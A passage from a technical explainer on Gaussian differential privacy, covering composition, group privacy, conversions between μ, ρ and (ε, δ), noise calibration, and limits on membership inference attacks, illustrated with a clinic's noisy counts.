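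For T releases with the same noise multiplier, each computed from the full data, the total is μ = √T/z. With z = 2, a hundred releases give μ = 5. To bring the total back to 0.5, the clinic would have to raise z to 20, which means ten times as much noise in every release. (Training on random batches costs less than this formula suggests, because most steps leave any given record out.)

The formula assumes that one person can affect every release. If the four counts instead cover four separate age groups, removing a patient changes only one of them and μ stays at 0.5. In *Making the Most of Parallel Composition in Differential Privacy*, Smith, Asghar and colleagues (2021) proved that when releases use separate parts of the data, their total μ is the largest of the individual values. They also wrote software that looks for queries that cannot overlap, which reduced the noise on sets of real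 census queries by 36% on average.

This rule also depends on the neighbouring relation. If a patient in one age group replaces a patient in another, one count falls by 1 and another rises by 1, so the vector of counts moves by √2 and μ is 0.71 instead of 0.5. Guerra-Balboa, Miranda-Pascual and colleagues (2023) point out in *Composition in Differential Privacy for General Granularity Notions* that the rule can fail completely for other mechanisms. For example, a mechanism that publishes the exact number of records reveals nothing under replacement, because replacing a record never changes that number. If the clinic ran this mechanism separately on each age group, it would publish the exact size of every group, and two of these sizes change when a patient from one group replaces a patient from another.

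### Splitting a fixed budget

Since the squares add up, a clinic can treat μ² as a budget and divide it among its queries. Suppose it wants a total μ of 1 for three releases: the number of patients with the diagnosis, the number of smokers, and the total number of appointments, capped at 50 per patient. An equal split gives each release a third of the budget. If the diagnosis count matters most, the clinic might give it 64% and the other two 18% each.

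| Release | Δ | Equal split: μ | Equal split: σ | Unequal split: μ | Unequal split: σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the diagnosis | 1 | 0.577 | 1.73 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Smokers | 1 | 0.577 | 1.73 | 0.424 | 2.36 |
| Appointments | 50 | 0.577 | 86.6 | 0.424 | 118 |

The unequal split reduces the noise in the diagnosis count by 28% and increases it by 36% in the other two releases. Both splits give patients the same guarantee, since 0.8² + 0.424² + 0.424² ≈ 1. A clinic that added the values of μ instead of their squares would think it had only 0.2 left for the other two releases after the diagnosis count. At 0.1 each, it would add noise of 10 to the count of smokers and 500 to the total of appointments, more than four times what it needs.

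### Groups of people

So far, μ has limited what an attacker can learn about one record. Suppose a family of four, all with the diagnosis, might be in the clinic's data. Including all four raises the count by 4, and the noise standard deviation is still 2, so μ for the family is 4/2 = 2. In general, a mechanism that is μ-GDP for one person is kμ-GDP for a group of k people.

For normal noise this follows from the distances. If changing one record moves the statistic by at most Δ, changing k records moves it by at most kΔ. Dong and colleagues proved it for every μ-GDP mechanism by changing one record at a time. Take a mechanism with μ = 0.5 and a test with an FPR of 10% on the original dataset. After one change, the test can give a positive answer at most 21.7% of the time. This dataset then becomes the starting point for the next change, with 21.7% as the FPR. Applying the Gaussian trade-off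 function again gives a positive rate of at most 38.9% after the second change, which is exactly the limit for μ = 1. In symbols,

G_μ(1 − G_ν(α)) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − ν − μ) = G_{μ+ν}(α),

so each further change adds its μ to the total.

This also explains the factor of two for clipped gradients. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so μ for replacement is at most twice the μ for adding or removing a record. The corresponding rule for the older parameters turns (ε, δ) into (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ), and *Beyond Membership* (2025) points out that this bound can be looser than necessary. For a clipped sum with z = 2, the rule converts ε = 1 and δ = 0.0068 into ε = 2 and δ = 0.025, while the exact δ at ε = 2 is 0.021.

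Group size has a much larger effect on μ than the number of releases. Four people in one count shift the same noisy number in the same direction, so their contributions add up to a shift of 4. If one person is in four counts, each with independent noise, the four shifts are at right angles to one another and their combined length is only 2. The table shows both effects for counts with σ = 2.

| Group in question | Counts published | μ | Highest TPR at 10% FPR |
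|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 | 0.5 | 21.7% |
| One person | 4 | 1 | 38.9% |
| Four people | 1 | 2 | 76.4% |
| Four people | 4 | 4 | 99.7% |

The group figures assume all the members change the result in the same direction. If only two of the four relatives have the diagnosis, the count changes by 2 and μ is 1. Two gradients at right angles, each of length C, together change a sum by 1.41C instead of 2C.

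The same calculation applies when one person has several records. If the clinic's software treats each visit as a separate record and reports μ = 0.5 per record, a patient with ten visits has the weaker guarantee of μ = 5. The clinic can avoid this by defining neighbouring datasets as those that differ in all of one patient's visits and setting the noise for the larger sensitivity.

### The relation to zero-concentrated differential privacy

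Some software keeps track of privacy with a different parameter, ρ, from *zero-concentrated differential privacy* (zCDP). A mechanism is ρ-zCDP if, for all neighbouring datasets and every order a above 1, the Rényi divergence of order a between the two output distributions is at most ρa. To calculate this divergence for N(μ,1) against N(0,1), we take the likelihood ratio exp(μx − μ²/2), raise it to the power a and average over draws x from N(0,1). The average is exp(a(a − 1)μ²/2). The divergence is the logarithm of this average divided by a − 1, which is aμ²/2. For a Gaussian mechanism, therefore,

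ρ = μ²/2 and μ = √(2ρ).

The clinic's count has ρ = 0.125. Under composition, the values of ρ add up, which is equivalent to adding the values of μ². Four counts therefore have a total ρ of 0.5 and a μ of 1, as before.

Every μ-GDP mechanism satisfies zCDP with ρ = μ²/2, but converting ρ back to μ is safe only for Gaussian mechanisms and their compositions. The yes-or-no answer that is truthful 62.2% of the time satisfies zCDP with ρ = 0.125, as the clinic's count does, so solving the formula for μ would give 0.5 instead of the correct 0.62.

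This limitation affects the two synthetic data programs studied in *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (Ganev, Annamalai and Kulynych, 2026). Both programs convert the user's ε and δ into ρ, and usually use part of it to choose which statistics to measure, through a mechanism that doesn't add normal noise. Ganev and colleagues fixed the choice of statistics in advance, so the whole budget went to normal noise and the formula applied. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gave a μ of 0.45, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.1.

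## How does μ convert to ε and δ, and back?

A μ-GDP guarantee includes an (ε, δ) pair for every ε from zero up. The smallest valid δ for each ε is

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

Most papers still report privacy as ε and δ, so readers need to convert in both directions. A value of μ can always be converted to an ε and δ pair. For the clinic's count, with μ = 0.5, an ε of 2 gives a δ of 0.0000094. Converting a pair to μ requires further knowledge of the mechanism, and without it there may be no finite μ.

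### The privacy loss

The *privacy loss* of an output is the natural logarithm of its likelihood ratio. A loss of 0 means the output is equally likely with or without the record, and a loss of 1 means it is about 2.7 times as likely with the record as without it. The privacy loss is random because the output is random.

For N(0,1) and N(μ,1) the likelihood ratio is exp(μx − μ²/2), so the loss is

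L = μx − μ²/2.

L is a linear function of x, so it is normally distributed whenever x is. With the record, x has mean μ, and L has mean μ² − μ²/2 = μ²/2. Without the record, x has mean 0, and L has mean −μ²/2. The variance of L is μ² in both cases. For the clinic's count, the loss averages 0.125 with the record and −0.125 without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A published count of 102.7 corresponds to x = 1.35 and a loss of 0.55, so that count is about 1.7 times as likely with the patient's record in the data as without it.

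For a given ε, δ has to cover the largest possible value of

P[event with the record] − e^ε · P[event without the record].

Outputs whose likelihood ratio is above e^ε increase this difference, and outputs whose ratio is below e^ε reduce it. The worst event therefore consists of all outputs with L > ε. L exceeds ε when x is above ε/μ + μ/2, so this event has probability Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) with the record and Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2) without it. Substituting these two probabilities gives the formula for δ(ε).

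With μ = 0.5 and ε = 2, the cut-off is x = 4.25, or a published count of 108.5. The probability that the count exceeds this is 0.0000884 with the record and 0.0000107 without it. Multiplying the second probability by e² gives 0.0000790, and subtracting that from the first gives δ = 0.0000094.

Balle and Wang (2018) derived the formula for the Gaussian mechanism this way in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*. They also proved that δ rises with the distance between the two exact results, so checking neighbouring datasets whose results differ by the full sensitivity is enough.

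### Why the pairs together are equivalent to μ

Dong and colleagues proved that a mechanism of any kind is μ-GDP if and only if it is (ε, δ(ε))-DP for every ε ≥ 0, where the formula above gives δ(ε). Their proof uses *convex duality*, which describes a convex curve by the straight lines that touch it from below.

The steeper line of an (ε, δ) guarantee has a height of 1 − δ − e^ε · α, and the trade-off function f must not go below it. The smallest valid δ is the one at which the line just touches the curve, so

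1 − δ(ε) = the minimum over α of f(α) + e^ε · α.

Mathematicians write this as δ(ε) = 1 + f*(−e^ε), where f*(y) = sup over α of yα − f(α) is the *convex conjugate* of f. For a Gaussian curve, the line touches where the attacker's threshold is ε/μ + μ/2, the same cut-off as in the privacy loss calculation.

Reversing the conjugate recovers the curve from δ(ε). Values of ε ≥ 0 give the steep half of the curve, left of the point where the two error rates are equal. The other half is its mirror image.

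Checking δ at a single value of ε is not enough to establish μ-GDP. At ε = 1, the yes-or-no answer that is truthful 62.2% of the time has a δ of zero and appears more private than the clinic's count. But at ε = 0, its δ is 0.245, higher than the count's 0.197.

### Calculating ε from μ, and μ from a pair

The ε that matches a chosen δ has to be found numerically, because the formula can't be rearranged to give ε. This is easy for a computer, since δ falls steadily as ε rises. For the clinic's count at δ = 0.00001, ε is 1.99. Kulynych and Honkela give ε for a range of μ and δ.

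| μ | δ = 10⁻⁵ | δ = 10⁻⁶ | δ = 10⁻⁷ | δ = 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 1.5 | 7.1 | 7.8 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

For a fixed δ, doubling μ more than doubles ε, because it doubles the standard deviation of the privacy loss but quadruples its mean. Reducing δ raises ε less, since the normal distribution has thin tails. At μ = 0.5, dividing δ by a thousand raises ε only from 2.0 to 2.7.

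In the other direction, suppose a hospital reports that its Gaussian mechanism satisfies (1, 0.00001)-DP. For a fixed ε, δ rises with μ, so only one value of μ matches the pair. We can find it by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. At μ = 0.5 the formula gives δ = 0.0068, which is too high, so μ is between 0 and 0.5. The midpoint, 0.25, gives δ = 0.0000029, which is too low, and the next midpoint, 0.375, gives δ = 0.00072, which is too high. The search converges to about μ = 0.27, and after 20 halvings the interval is less than a millionth wide.

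The calculation needs accurate values of Φ. Liu and colleagues warn of *catastrophic cancellation*, in which subtracting two nearly equal numbers magnifies small errors in them. At μ = 0.25 and ε = 1, the two terms of the formula are 0.0000533 and 0.0000504. A 1% error in the first term would change δ by 18%.

### How much noise a pair requires

A clinic may start with a target pair and need to know how much noise to add. The classical rule is

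σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε,

where ln is the natural logarithm. The rule is valid only for ε below 1. For a count with Δ = 1, a target of ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 gives σ = 9.69.

Balle and Wang's *analytic Gaussian mechanism* instead uses the exact formula, with μ = Δ/σ, and searches for the smallest σ that keeps δ within the target. For the same pair, this gives σ = 7.03, which reduces the noise standard deviation by 27% and the variance by 47%. In Balle and Wang's experiments, exact calibration removed at least a third of the variance. The classical noise gives more privacy than the clinic asked for, with an actual ε of about 0.35 at the same δ, but it makes the published count less accurate.

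The classical proof overestimates the noise in two steps. It first requires the privacy loss to exceed ε with probability at most δ, which ignores the second term of the exact formula. For the clinic's count, the loss exceeds 2 with probability 0.0000884, more than nine times the δ given by the exact formula. The proof then replaces the tail of the normal distribution with a simpler upper bound, which raises the noise further.

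The first step weakens the result most when ε is close to zero. With the record present, the privacy loss is positive more than half the time, so this kind of proof cannot establish (0, δ)-DP for any δ below 0.5. The classical rule requires noise that grows without limit as ε approaches zero, yet the clinic's count satisfies (0, 0.198)-DP with a σ of only 2.

For large ε, the classical formula can give too little noise. Balle and Wang proved that, for any δ of practical interest, σ must be at least Δ/√(2ε) when ε is large, while the classical σ shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/ε. At ε = 10 and δ = 0.00001, the classical formula gives σ = 0.484 for a count, but the exact requirement is 0.500. With σ = 0.484, the true δ at ε = 10 is 0.000023, more than twice the target.

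These differences also matter to someone who calculates μ from a published (ε, δ) pair. If the clinic used the classical rule and reported (0.5, 0.00001), a reader who assumes exact calibration would calculate μ = 0.142, while the true value is 0.103. The reader's value is a valid guarantee, but it overstates the privacy loss. For a Gaussian mechanism, any valid pair gives an upper limit on μ, and a pair with the smallest valid δ for its ε gives μ exactly.

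### Why comparing ε alone can go wrong

Gomez and colleagues compared two Gaussian mechanisms. The one with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than the one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵, as converting both to the same δ shows.

| | ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ | ε at δ = 10⁻⁹ | μ | σ for a count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mechanism | 5.7 | 8 | 1.26 | 0.79 |
| Second mechanism | 6 | 8.3 | 1.31 | 0.76 |

The first mechanism adds slightly more noise, so it has the lower ε at every δ. Its ε of 8 looks higher only because it is paired with a δ ten thousand times smaller.

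### From pure differential privacy to μ

When all we know is that a mechanism satisfies pure DP with some ε, we can still calculate a valid μ:

μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^ε + 1)).

This conversion gives μ = 0.62 for ε = 0.5, μ = 1.23 for ε = 1, and μ = 2.36 for ε = 2. When ε is small, μ is about 1.25 times ε.

The trade-off function for pure DP consists of two straight lines, one from the top left of the graph to a corner where both error rates are 1/(e^ε + 1), and one from there to the bottom right. The two error rates on the Gaussian curve are equal at Φ(−μ/2), and the formula sets μ so that this point falls on the corner. Each straight line then joins two points on the Gaussian curve. Because the Gaussian curve is convex, it never rises above these lines, so it lies on or below the pure-DP guarantee at every FPR, which is what μ-GDP requires.

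No smaller μ works for every mechanism with a given ε, because randomized response, which gives the true yes-or-no answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), reaches the corner of the ε-DP trade-off curve. Many mechanisms satisfy GDP with a smaller μ. For example, a count with Laplace noise that satisfies pure DP with ε = 1 is 1.03-GDP, but someone who knew only its ε would have to report μ = 1.23.

The difference is larger for the *exponential mechanism*, which picks an option from a list with probabilities that rise exponentially with each option's score. The synthetic data programs that Ganev and colleagues audited use it to choose which statistics to measure. Pure DP allows the privacy loss to be anywhere from −ε to ε, a range of width 2ε, but the exponential mechanism keeps it within a range of width ε for each pair of neighbouring datasets. Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026), in *Optimal Conversion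 from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*, proved that this narrower range lets us replace ε with ε/2 in the formula. For ε = 1, this lowers μ from 1.23 to 0.62. If a program combines the exponential mechanism with normal noise, we can add the squares of the two μ's as usual.

### Why a lone pair with δ above zero gives no μ

A mechanism can satisfy the same (1, 0.0069) pair as the clinic's count without being μ-GDP for any finite μ. Suppose a mechanism answers the question "does this patient have the diagnosis?" With probability 0.0069, it gives the true answer and marks it as certain. Otherwise it gives an unmarked answer, which is true 73% of the time. The unmarked answers satisfy pure DP with ε = 1, and δ covers the marked ones, so the whole mechanism is (1, 0.0069)-DP. Gomez and colleagues call this *leaky randomized response*.

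An attacker who guesses "present" only after a marked "yes" never makes a false accusation, yet identifies 0.69% of the patients who have the diagnosis. Under μ-GDP, an attacker with an FPR of zero must also have a TPR of zero, so this mechanism doesn't satisfy μ-GDP for any finite μ. A Gaussian curve that allows a TPR of 0.69% at an FPR of one in a billion requires a μ of at least 3.5. At an FPR of 10⁻¹⁰⁰, it requires at least 18.8, and the required μ keeps growing as the FPR approaches zero.

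A finite list of (ε, δ) pairs has the same problem if every δ in the list is above zero, because even the smallest δ allows some members to be identified with certainty. To establish a finite μ, we need to know how δ behaves as ε grows without limit.

Liu and colleagues turned this into a test. For a Gaussian curve, δ eventually falls about as fast as exp(−ε²/(2μ²)). They proved that a mechanism is μ-GDP for some finite μ if and only if its privacy profile, the full curve of δ against ε, falls at least this quickly for some μ. In practice, we calculate

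ε² / (−2 ln δ(ε))

and see whether it approaches a finite limit as ε grows. The square root of the limit is a lower bound on μ, though the mechanism may need a larger μ because of its behaviour at small ε. When δ reaches zero at some finite ε, as it does with Laplace noise, the limit is zero and a finite μ exists. For the lone pair, δ stays at 0.0069 however large ε becomes, so the expression grows without limit.

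A guarantee can fail this test even when δ approaches zero. One example from Liu and colleagues is a protocol for federated learning, where many users' devices contribute to a shared model. Its published guarantee for n users and m messages requires m to be more than 10 · ln(n/(εδ)). With n and m fixed, δ falls only in proportion to 1/ε, which is far too slow to give a finite μ. Liu and colleagues also describe a way to post-process the output of such algorithms so that the result satisfies GDP.

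### What is lost by going through Rényi or concentrated DP

Many accounting programs add up Rényi divergences over several releases, then convert the total to ε and δ or to error rates.

Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*, proved which conversion to error rates is the best possible. The conversion starts with the limit on the divergence at a single order. Any attack turns the mechanism's output into a guess of "present" or "absent". This is post-processing, so it cannot increase the divergence. The guess is "present" with probability FPR if the record is absent and TPR if it is present. An attack can reach a pair of error rates only if the divergence between these two distributions of the guess, in both directions, is within the limit. This gives a lowest possible FNR for each FPR. The conversion repeats the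 calculation for every order from 0.5 upward and keeps the highest lower limit at each FPR.

Zhu, Dong and Wang described this rule in an appendix to *Optimal Accounting of Differential Privacy via Characteristic Function* (2021) and conjectured that it was optimal. Riess and colleagues proved this by showing that for every point on the resulting curve, some mechanism with a yes-or-no output satisfies all the divergence limits and has exactly the error rates at that point. Any rule that gave a higher curve from the same divergences would be wrong for that mechanism.

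Even this conversion underestimates the protection that normal noise gives. For the clinic's count, the two error rates on the exact trade-off function are equal at 40.1%. If we calculate the count's Rényi divergences at every order and convert them back, the rates are equal at 37.7%. The conversion can't guarantee a higher figure because a yes-or-no answer that is truthful 62.3% of the time satisfies the same divergence limits. The loss depends on the mechanism. Riess and colleagues proved that the conversion recovers the exact trade-off function for a yes-or-no answer that is equally likely to be truthful whether the true answer is yes or no.

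If a program reports only the ρ of zero-concentrated DP, and the noise may not be normal, √(2ρ) is not a safe value for μ. Chen and colleagues found the smallest μ that is valid for every ρ-zCDP mechanism. To calculate it, first find the t that solves

ρ = t · tanh(t/2),

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. This t is the ε of the yes-or-no answer that uses up exactly ρ, so the pure-DP formula then gives μ = −2Φ⁻¹(1/(e^t + 1)).

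The clinic's count has ρ = 0.125, which gives t = 0.505 and μ = 0.63. Converting from μ to ρ and back therefore raises μ from 0.5 to 0.63, although the noise has not changed. Chen and colleagues' limits imply that this round trip always raises μ by at least 25%, and that the increase approaches 100% as ρ grows. A limit on the Rényi divergence at a single order is weaker still, and in general gives no finite μ.

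The loss also depends on whether the conversion takes place before or after composition. For four counts with ρ = 0.125 each, adding the ρ's first gives a total of 0.5, which converts to a μ of 1.28. Converting each count first gives four μ's of 0.63, which combine to 1.26. Chen and colleagues proved that converting before composition is always at least as good for ρ-zCDP mechanisms. Someone who knows that the noise is normal can use the exact total μ of 1.

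Converting from ρ to ε and δ can also lose precision. A ρ-zCDP mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)), a standard formula that gives the clinic's count an ε of 2.52 at δ = 0.00001. The exact value is 1.99. Tighter formulas exist, but software doesn't always use the best one.

The synthetic data programs that Ganev and colleagues tested also used a conservative conversion of this kind, which gave a μ of only 0.45 for ε = 1 and δ = 0.01. The exact formula would have allowed 0.53, so the programs added about 18% more noise than the requested ε and δ required.

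## How well can a membership inference attack do against a given μ?

If a release is μ-GDP, the TPR of every membership inference attack obeys

TPR ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(FPR) + μ).

For the clinic's count, with μ = 0.5, an attacker who accepts an FPR of 1% can identify at most 3.4% of members. At μ = 2, the limit for the same FPR is 37%. The same curve also limits an attack's overall accuracy, and how well an attacker can guess a record's contents or be sure that it was used.

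### Limits on advantage and accuracy

The TPR limit is the Gaussian trade-off function rewritten in terms of TPR. Under μ-GDP, an attack's FNR is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − μ), so its TPR is at most one minus that value. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) equals −Φ⁻¹(FPR) and 1 − Φ(−t) equals Φ(t), which gives the formula above. For μ = 0.5 and an FPR of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33. Adding μ gives −1.83, so the TPR is at most Φ(−1.83), or 3.4%.

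Researchers often summarise an attack with one number instead of a curve. A common choice is the *advantage*, the largest difference TPR − FPR that an attack can reach. An attacker who guesses "present" above a threshold t has a difference of Φ(μ − t) − Φ(−t). Lowering t increases this difference as long as it adds more true positives than false positives. The two balance where the normal densities are equal, which is halfway between the means, at t = μ/2. Therefore

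advantage ≤ Φ(μ/2) − Φ(−μ/2) = 2Φ(μ/2) − 1.

For the clinic, this is the cut-off of 100.5, where the advantage is 59.9% − 40.1%, or about 20%. *Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit 𝜖 in differentially private deep learning* (Bernau, Eibl and colleagues, 2021) derives the same limit for normal noise. The attacker in that paper starts out considering the two neighbouring datasets equally likely, then picks the one that makes the output more likely.

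If a fair coin decides whether the record goes into the data, the attacker's accuracy is (1 + advantage)/2, which is at most Φ(μ/2).

Another common summary is the area under the ROC curve, which plots TPR against FPR. This area is the probability that the attack gives a higher score to an output produced with the record than to one produced without it, so blind guessing gives 50%. For the Gaussian curve, the two scores can be treated as independent draws from N(μ,1) and N(0,1). Their difference is normal with mean μ and variance 2, so the area is Φ(μ/√2).

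All four limits hold for every μ-GDP mechanism, whatever noise it uses, because no attack's ROC curve can rise above the Gaussian curve for that μ. The table gives their values. The TPR and advantage figures are from Gomez and colleagues.

| μ | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR | Advantage | Accuracy, even odds | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14% | 1.3% | 11.9% | 4.0% | 52.0% | 52.8% |
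| 0.5 | 0.48% | 3.4% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 59.9% | 63.8% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 69.1% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 13.8% | 37.2% | 76.4% | 68.3% | 84.1% | 92.1% |

Up to about μ = 1, the advantage limit is close to 0.4 times μ.

### Why low false positive rates matter

An attack can have poor accuracy and still expose some people. Suppose an attack correctly flags 1% of members, wrongly flags 0.01% of non-members, and labels everyone else "absent". With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is 50.5%, barely better than tossing a coin. But among 10,000 of each, it flags 100 members and only one non-member, so nearly everyone it flags was in the data.

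Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms*, note that researchers had considered some models private because attacks on them had low accuracy. Later work showed that attackers could identify a small group of such models' training examples with very high precision.

A limit of 1% on the advantage would not rule out the attack above, but a limit on μ can. A TPR of 1% at an FPR of 0.01% requires μ to be at least

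Φ⁻¹(0.01) − Φ⁻¹(0.0001) = 1.39.

At μ = 0.5, an attack with that FPR can identify at most 0.064% of members, or about six out of 10,000.

The ratio of TPR to FPR shows the risk at low FPRs more clearly than the difference does. At μ = 1, the largest ratio is 3.9 at an FPR of 10%, 9.2 at 1%, and 18 at 0.1%. According to Kulynych and Honkela, it reaches 55 at an FPR of 0.001%. An attacker who guesses "present" less often can therefore trust each guess more, but will identify fewer members.

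### What a lone (ε, δ) pair hides

Suppose a report gives only ε = 2 and δ = 0.00001 for a Gaussian mechanism. The mechanism has μ = 0.5, like the clinic's count, but a reader who doesn't know that the noise is normal has to assume the worst mechanism that satisfies the pair. Kulynych, in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, a blog post about reporting privacy guarantees, uses this example. For the lone pair, the two error rates can both be as low as

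(1 − δ)/(1 + e^ε) = 11.9%,

so an attacker with an FPR of about 12% could have a TPR of about 88%. With μ = 0.5, the TPR at that FPR is at most 25%.

| FPR | Highest TPR, knowing only (2, 0.00001) | Highest TPR, knowing μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.075% | 0.064% |
| 0.1% | 0.74% | 0.48% |
| 1% | 7.4% | 3.4% |
| 10% | 73.9% | 21.7% |
| 12% | 88.1% | 25.0% |
| 50% | 93.2% | 69.1% |

The two limits are close at very low FPRs and meet at about 0.001%, where the line for this pair touches the Gaussian curve. The lone pair is most misleading for attacks that make a moderate number of false accusations, and these attacks determine the advantage. The highest advantage under a lone pair is

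(e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1),

which is 76% here, while the limit from μ is 20%.

The difference affects how people judge the larger values of ε common in machine learning. At ε = 10, a single (ε, δ) pair allows an attack accuracy above 99.99% when membership and non-membership are equally likely, so the guarantee looks worthless. A Gaussian mechanism with ε = 10 at δ = 0.00001 has μ = 2, which limits accuracy to 84%. This protection is still weak, but even the best attack guesses wrong about one time in six.

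Mahloujifar and colleagues had already found a gap of this kind for models trained with noisy gradients. In their version of the attack, the adversary chooses a dataset and one extra example, and a fair coin toss decides whether that example is included in training. The adversary then sees the result and guesses whether the example was included. For a training run with ε = 4, they calculated a limit of about 0.36 on the adversary's advantage, compared with about 0.97 from an earlier formula that used only ε and δ. Their limit is close to the one μ would give, since a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 4 at δ = 0.00001 has μ = 0.92, which limits the advantage to at most 0.35.

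They derived the limit from the whole distribution of the noisy training steps. When every step uses the full dataset, their result agrees with the composition rule for μ. They also tried a shortcut, Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the advantage using the average privacy loss. For normal noise, this bound is μ/2. At μ = 1 it is 50%, while the exact limit is 38%. From μ = 2 upward it is at least 100%, so it no longer limits the advantage.

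These figures apply to adding or removing a record. To cover replacing a record, Mahloujifar and colleagues suggest doubling the advantage, which is safe but can overstate the risk. For clipped gradients with μ = 1 under the add-or-remove relation, doubling gives an advantage of 77%. Replacement doubles μ to 2, for which the formula gives 68%.

### From error rates to belief

Neither the TPR nor the FPR answers the question a patient might ask: if an attacker decides that I was in the data, how likely is the attacker to be right? The answer also depends on what the attacker believed beforehand. By Bayes' rule, after a guess of "present",

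posterior odds = prior odds × TPR/FPR.

The odds are the probability that the record was in the data divided by the probability that it was not. A prior of 50% gives odds of 1, and a prior of 1% gives odds of 1/99.

When μ = 1, an attack with an FPR of 1% has a TPR of at most 9.24%, so a guess of "present" multiplies the odds that the record is present by at most 9.24. That guess can raise an attacker's belief from 50% to at most 90% (odds of 9.24 to 1), or from 1% to at most 8.5% (odds of 9.24 to 99).

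We can check the second figure by counting over 10,000 separate releases, each with a different target, where 100 of the targets are members. The attack flags about nine of the members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members, so only about nine of the roughly 108 people it flags are members.

The table shows the highest belief an attacker can reach after a guess of "present" for each μ.

| μ | From 50%, at 1% FPR | From 50%, at 0.1% FPR | From 1%, at 1% FPR | From 1%, at 0.1% FPR |
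|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57% | 58% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| 0.5 | 77% | 83% | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 8.5% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 97% | 99% | 27% | 58% |

A guess of "absent" multiplies the odds of membership by FNR/(1 − FPR). With μ = 1 and an FPR of 1%, this factor is 0.92, so a prior of 50% falls only to 48%. The attacker therefore learns very little about most people but a good deal about the few the attack flags.

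A high final belief doesn't always mean the release was harmful. If nearly everyone in a village attends the clinic, an attacker might start out 90% sure that a certain villager is a patient. With μ = 0.5 and an FPR of 1%, the release could raise that to 97%, but most of the attacker's confidence came from knowing where the person lives. μ limits how much the release can change the odds at each FPR, but no privacy parameter can limit what the attacker already knew.

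### Can an attacker ever be almost certain?

Under μ-GDP, an attacker who guesses "present" rarely enough can be almost certain that those guesses are correct. This is a fair objection to Gaussian noise, because pure differential privacy (ε-DP) rules it out by keeping TPR/FPR at or below e^ε. When members and non-members are equally common, the attacker's *precision*, the share of "present" guesses that are correct, is therefore at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). For ε = 1 this is 73%, no matter how selective the attacker is.

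No such cap exists for any μ above zero. With normal noise the likelihood ratio has no upper limit, so an attacker who waits for a sufficiently extreme output can be as confident as desired. Kulynych and Honkela calculated the highest precision for attacks that identify a given share of members, which is their *recall* (another name for the TPR). At μ = 1, an attack with a recall of 1% can have an FPR as low as

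Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.01) − 1) = 0.044%,

and its precision on balanced data is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.00044), or about 96%. With a recall of 0.001%, precision can reach 99.3%. Even at μ = 0.5, the corresponding figures are 81% and 91%.

One reply is that such outputs are very rare when μ is small. To reach 99% precision on balanced data, the attacker needs a cut-off so high that recall is at most 18% for μ = 2, about 0.005% for μ = 1, and less than one in a billion billion for μ = 0.5. In the clinic's case, the published count would have to exceed 118 when the true count is 101.

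The next table gives the probability that, when a patient's record is in the data, the published output raises an attacker's belief that it is there from 50% to above a certain level. The attacker here uses the exact output instead of a yes-or-no guess. The belief exceeds b when the privacy loss is above ln(b/(1 − b)), and the privacy loss is normally distributed with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ.

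| μ | Belief above 90% | Belief above 95% | Belief above 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0017% | 0.0000009% | Effectively never |
| 1 | 4.5% | 0.73% | 0.002% |
| 2 | 46% | 32% | 9.7% |

This reply is convincing for μ = 0.5 but not for μ = 2, where an attacker could be 99% sure that a patient is in the data for nearly one patient in ten. At μ = 1, whether it is convincing depends on how many people are in the data. An attack with a recall of 0.01% could correctly identify about 100 of a million members while wrongly flagging only about one of a million non-members. The organisation that holds the data may therefore be unable to ignore a risk that is negligible for any one person. The attacker also knows which outputs are extreme and can choose to act only on those. Kulynych and Honkela accordingly recommend a smaller μ for general use than for settings where low-probability events can be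 ignored.

Under (ε, δ)-DP, an attacker who starts at 50% can exceed a belief of 1/(1 + e^(−ε)) with probability greater than δ. For the clinic's count at ε = 2, that belief is 88%, and the attacker exceeds it with a probability of about nine times δ. Bernau and colleagues state that this probability is at most δ, which is the reading of δ that Kifer and colleagues warn against.

Pure differential privacy also has drawbacks. Suppose the clinic replaced its normal noise with Laplace noise of the same standard deviation, 2. Patients would be better protected against rare, confident accusations, because the release would satisfy pure DP with ε = 0.71 and precision on balanced data could never exceed 67%. With normal noise, an attacker with a recall of 1% can reach 81%. But patients would be less protected against an attacker who guesses about everyone. The highest advantage would rise from 20%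 to 30%, because the Laplace distribution has a sharper peak, which makes a shift of 1 easier to notice near the centre.

The cap also matters less as ε grows. At ε = 5 it is 99.3%, so pure DP with a large ε doesn't prevent confident guesses either.

### Guessing what a record contains

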